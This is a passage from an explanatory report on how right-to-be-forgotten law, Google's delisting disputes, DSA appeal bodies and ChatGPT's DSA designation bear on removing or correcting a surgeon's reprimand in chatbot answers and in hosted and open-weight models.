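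Erdos supported the Spanish fine but thought regulators had dismissed publishers' interests too readily, since publishers have a right to impart information. He argued that, before sending any notice, Google should have the owner sign a binding contract not to spread the requester's data. His later article, *Disclosure, Exposure and the ʻRight to be Forgottenʼ after Google Spain*, accepts a notice only where it is reasonably necessary and limited to specific purposes, such as checking legality. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 was more critical of the Swedish order. The group's lawyer called the order "worrying" in its *Right to be Forgotten*.

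Google lost at every level of the Swedish courts, though its fine was reduced from 75 million kronor to 50 million. In November 2020 a Stockholm court upheld 50 million of the fine and cut the other 25 million to 2 million (Edvardsen, *Swedish court rejects Google's appeal in RTBF case*). A year later an appeal court agreed that the notices were illegal and set the total at 50 million (Lexology, *Swedish court upholds Google fine*). The fine became final in December 2022, when the Supreme Administrative Court turned down Google's last appeal (MLex, *Google's Swedish GDPR fine becomes final after appeal fails at top court*, 2022).

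The authority's order allows Google to notify an owner if the requester asks Google to. By February 2024 Google's notices no longer gave the address of the delisted page, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Removed Details From Right To Be Forgotten EU Takedown Notices* (2024). Omitting the address protects requesters, but an owner who doesn't know which page Google delisted can't object.

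### Whom to tell about the reprimand

The developer should not tell the newspaper that it has stopped using the article in answers about Dr Keller. A reporter could use the notice to write a new story about the surgeon's request, and the chatbot might retrieve that story the following week. If the newspaper might hold evidence that would change the decision, the developer should ask for it before deciding, under a written promise of confidentiality. Often it can ask about the facts without mentioning a request.

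A correction carries less risk. If the newspaper printed 2014 and the board's letter gives 2012, telling the editor could get the mistake fixed at its source, provided the developer isn't about to delete the reprimand anyway.

The patients' group already knows about the reprimand and has objected to its removal, so the developer should tell the group the outcome and the reasons, but not share the private documents Dr Keller supplied. The novelist needs to know only that the developer changed something that could have affected answers about her, and that it tested those answers. Describing the change would tell her about the reprimand, which she may never have heard of.

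Other users can see a general notice. Fortune reported that Google's results pages carried a notice that some results "may have been removed under data protection law in Europe". A chatbot could show a similar notice under its answers about private individuals. It should appear whether or not the person has asked for a removal, because if it appeared only under Dr Keller's name, patients would infer that she had something to hide.

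### A log that doesn't repeat the removed information

Without a public record, outsiders can't tell whether a developer deletes too much. But a detailed record can become an index of everything people wanted removed. Spain's authority worried about this with Lumen, a public database in the United States that collects takedown requests. When people searched for certain names, Google told them it had removed a result after a legal request and directed them to Lumen for more information. The notices the authority found concerned older claims. Google told the authority that it had not yet sent Lumen any requests based on the 2014 ruling, but would probably do so in some form.

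Removing names from the log isn't enough to hide who made a request. A determined reader could identify Dr Keller from an entry that reads "surgeon, reprimand from 2012, request granted". The reader could ask the chatbot about each of the twelve surgeons on the board's list from that year, just as a website owner could search for each name on a page. The surgeon whose reprimand the chatbot left out would be the one who had made the request.

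Publishing totals is safer. If the developer decides 120 requests about professional discipline in a quarter and grants 30, readers can see from those two numbers how strict it is without identifying anyone. The developer should merge any category with only a few cases into a larger one, and publish quarterly so that readers can't match an entry to an answer that changed the day before.

Some cases also need a written explanation that others can learn from. The EDPB keeps a public register of regulators' final decisions. Erasure is the most common subject, with more than 500 decisions. A developer could publish summaries of its hardest cases, changing details that might identify the person.

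The developer can usually log a correction's old value, new value and source. But an entry such as "Dr Keller's reprimand: 2014 changed to 2012" repeats that she was reprimanded. If the developer later grants her deletion request, it has to remove that entry too.

### Internal review, the regulator and the courts

If the developer refuses her request, Dr Keller's quickest appeal is to the developer itself. A second member of staff, who had no part in the refusal, should look at the file afresh. The GDPR doesn't require this step, and she doesn't have to take it. It is worth having mainly because it takes little effort and can correct a refusal where staff had the right evidence but weighed it badly.

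She can also complain to a data protection authority. IMY (2022) confirms that Article 77 of the GDPR allows this when a search engine refuses a request. The authority can order the company to act, but this can be slow. In one of the complaints behind the Swedish fine, a discussion thread exposed somebody's ethnicity, religion, mental health and sexual preferences. The authority opened its investigation in May 2015 and ordered Google to delist a page of the thread by August 2017. In June 2018, that page still came up in a search for the person's name.

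Google had delisted the thread's first page but not the second, whose address differed by two characters. It said the person had not specifically asked for the second page, although they had complained about "the whole thread". Google finally delisted the second page in October 2018, on the day they filed a new request. A chatbot's developer could make a similar mistake by blocking one wording of a claim and leaving others. After a successful appeal, the developer should rerun its test questions and send the results to the person who won.

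Dr Keller can also sue the developer or challenge the authority's decision in court. A judge's order is binding, but the Swedish litigation took two years and nine months from fine to final ruling, and patients could read about the reprimand throughout a case that long.

A court can also overrule a community that has applied its own rules. Caesar DePaço, a businessman, sued the Wikimedia Foundation in Portugal over Wikipedia's coverage of him, and Portuguese courts ordered the Foundation to take down certain statements. In August 2025 its staff removed them from the English article and told editors not to put them back. A chatbot developer under such an order would have to tell its panel or reviewers that a court had required the removal, or they might restore the statement in good faith.

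### Dispute bodies for social media

Article 21 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, also lets people in the EU take a social media platform's decision about content or an account to a certified private body instead of a court. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. Users pay nothing to submit a dispute. The centre asks the platform for the content and checks whether the decision followed the platform's own rules. Its rulings aren't binding, but platforms must engage with the centre in good faith.

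Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) counts nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025, more than 3,300 of them within the Centre's remit. Its *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers an overlapping period from April 2025 to March 2026, counts more than 24,000 disputes, about 12,400 of them eligible. Decisions took 65 days on average.

| Outcome, April 2025 to March 2026 | Decisions | Share |
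|---|---:|---:|
| Centre saw the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| Centre saw the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Platform sent no content, so the user won by default | 7,378 | 72% |

Users won 88% of these decisions, but mostly because the platform had sent the centre nothing to review. When the centre saw the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. People who think they have a good case are more likely to complain, so this doesn't mean platforms get most decisions wrong. The centre agreed with the platform in all 12 cases it reviewed where a post had been removed as misinformation.

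A user who wins by default may see no change, and the centre still lacks consistent data on whether platforms carry out its decisions. It received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts and could review fewer than 150. YouTube said it withheld material because the centre lacked privacy safeguards for users' data, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. A body that reviewed a chatbot's decisions would need Dr Keller's private documents and the developer's test results, so it would have to resolve that privacy objection before it opened.

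The system can work when platforms cooperate. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, although the picture complied with Meta's rules. The centre recommended restoring it for adults, and Meta put it back in March.

### What ChatGPT's designation adds

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA, and Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms. Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to be designated. All three services had declared at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. They have until January 2027 to meet the extra duties that come with designation, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

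Those duties include assessing and reducing systemic risks from the service and its algorithms, such as the spread of illegal content, as the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) explains. The DSA also requires independent audits and lets vetted researchers request data. OpenAI may therefore have to consider whether false claims about people, or excessive blocking of names, amount to a systemic risk.

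The designation doesn't give Dr Keller a right of appeal. Articles 20 and 21 of the DSA, on internal complaints and dispute bodies, apply to online platforms, meaning services that store and publish material at their users' request. They don't apply to search engines. If Reddit refused to remove a user's post about the reprimand, she could take the refusal to a certified dispute body that covered Reddit, but she couldn't do the same if OpenAI refused to act on a ChatGPT answer that repeated the post. The designation doesn't change her rights under the GDPR.

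### Whether affected users should be able to appeal

The patients' group and the novelist are in a weaker position, because the GDPR gives people rights only over their own data. The novelist cannot appeal if the chatbot stops answering questions about her books, and the group cannot appeal a deletion.

If only people whose requests are refused appeal, the system is biased towards deletion. Suppose the developer wrongly refuses 100 deletion requests and wrongly grants another 100. If half of the wrongful refusals are overturned on appeal, 50 remain, along with all 100 wrongful deletions. Staff who dislike having their decisions overturned will also learn that granting a doubtful request is safer than refusing it.

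Social media offers some evidence that appeals are workable for people and organisations who want a platform to remove somebody else's content. They brought 39% of the eligible disputes at Appeals Centre Europe. The centre sided with them in 63% of the cases it reviewed, compared with 52% for users who wanted their own content restored.

There are good arguments against extending this to chatbots. Someone who complains about a post can already see it, but telling patients what the developer deleted, so that they could appeal, would undo the deletion. A popular chatbot also has millions of users, and a company or a hostile former partner could wear a requester down with repeated appeals. Dr Keller might give up her request if she knew strangers could contest it for months.

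A limited right of appeal would avoid most of these problems. People should be able to appeal if they objected before the decision or can show that answers about themselves or their work got worse. This would cover the group and the novelist. The person hearing the appeal can read Dr Keller's documents without passing them on, and the deletion should stay in force until the appeal is decided.

For patients who can't know what is missing, an outside reviewer could check a random sample of granted requests. If the developer grants 3,000 requests a month and the reviewer spends 20 minutes on each of 150, the work takes 50 hours. Six mistakes in the sample would suggest an error rate of about 4% (plausible range 1.5% to 8.5%), or 120 wrongful deletions a month. The reviewer would miss most of those 120 but could tell whether staff were deleting too readily, without anyone having to announce individual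 deletions.

### Copies the developer doesn't control

An appeal against the developer affects only the models that the developer runs. Other companies may hold copies of the original weights or of a version that someone has trained further. Grasshoff and colleagues set out three situations with different duties.

If the developer keeps the weights and offers only a service, it has one model to update. If it has given the weights to selected companies, Article 19 of the GDPR requires it to tell them about an erasure or correction. The CNIL says it should also send them an updated model and, if necessary, require them by contract to use it. If the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, its only duty is under Article 17(2), to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to inform others of an erasure. Grasshoff and colleagues find no comparable duty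 for corrections to a public model, so a wrong year could stay in circulation without the developer breaching Article 17(2).

The companies in this chain usually know only the ones directly before and after them. One developer publishes a model, a second trains it on medical text, a third merges the result with another model, and a doctor-comparison website runs the merged model. Grasshoff and colleagues call all these derived versions "models in the dark", after a Persian expression for unseen contributors. Dr Keller sees the website and may not know there was an original developer. If she complains only to the website or only to the original developer, other models in the chain may keep the reprimand.

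The developer also cannot recall weights it has published. People can run the files without contacting the developer and copy them without telling anyone. Meta's Llama models had passed a billion downloads by March 2025. Grasshoff and colleagues suggest that published models could include an update mechanism like those in other software, but acknowledge that users may not install the updates and that the files are large. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so sending a new version to 1,000 companies means transferring 140 terabytes. Updating the original may also not remove the reprimand from a model made by combining it with others.

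Sending only the difference would take far less data. The smallest edit to a single layer, of the kind described earlier, has the form:

Δ = r k\*ᵀ / (k\*ᵀ k\*)

If the subject's pattern, k\*, and the change in the layer's output, r, each have 8,000 numbers, the edit fits in about 32 kilobytes. But anyone who receives it can recover the direction of k\*, run a list of surgeons' names through the old model and see whose pattern matches. The update would expose Dr Keller much as Google's notices exposed people to website owners. Sending the whole new model doesn't solve this, because a recipient who kept the old one can recover the edit by subtracting one from the other.

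If a change log listed the deletions, every downloader would know what to look for in the old version of the model. The developer should therefore combine many deletions in each new version, and describe it on the download page as an update that includes data protection changes. The developer should also withdraw the old version from its own page and ask other sites that host copies to do the same.

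### The reprimand in a hosted and an open-weight model

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published. Dr Keller's requests would have very different results depending on whether the model was open-weight or ran only on the developer's own computers.

| | Hosted by the developer | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the reprimand out of answers | One filter covers the developer's service | Each operator has to add its own filter |
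| Removing it from the weights | The developer replaces its model | The developer publishes a new version, but old copies still work |
| Correcting the year | Reaches all users with the update | Reaches users whose operator installs the update |
| Restoring the reprimand after an appeal | The developer switches off the filter | A third version joins the two already in use |
| Checking for side effects | Outsiders can only question the service | Anyone can compare the versions, including people looking for the deletion |

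Suppose 100 patients a month ask the developer's chatbot about her and another 50 ask websites that run downloaded copies of the model. If the filter works, the first 100 no longer read about the reprimand. If the websites that handle 60% of the other 50 questions install a corrected version, the remaining 20 patients a month can still read about it, and possibly nobody knows which websites those patients use.

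Open weights do have an advantage for the novelist. With a hosted model she has to trust the developer's account of its tests, but with an open one she could ask a researcher to test the old and new versions with the same questions about her books. If the new version did worse, an operator could return to the old one and filter out the reprimand instead.

If Dr Keller finds a website that uses an old copy of the model, she can send its operator a request, because an operator that answers the public's questions about her generally has its own duties under the GDPR. A filter on that website would protect her just as well as one on the developer's service. She can't write to operators she doesn't know about, so the developer of an open-weight model should test it for memorised personal data, and deal with outstanding requests, before publishing the weights.
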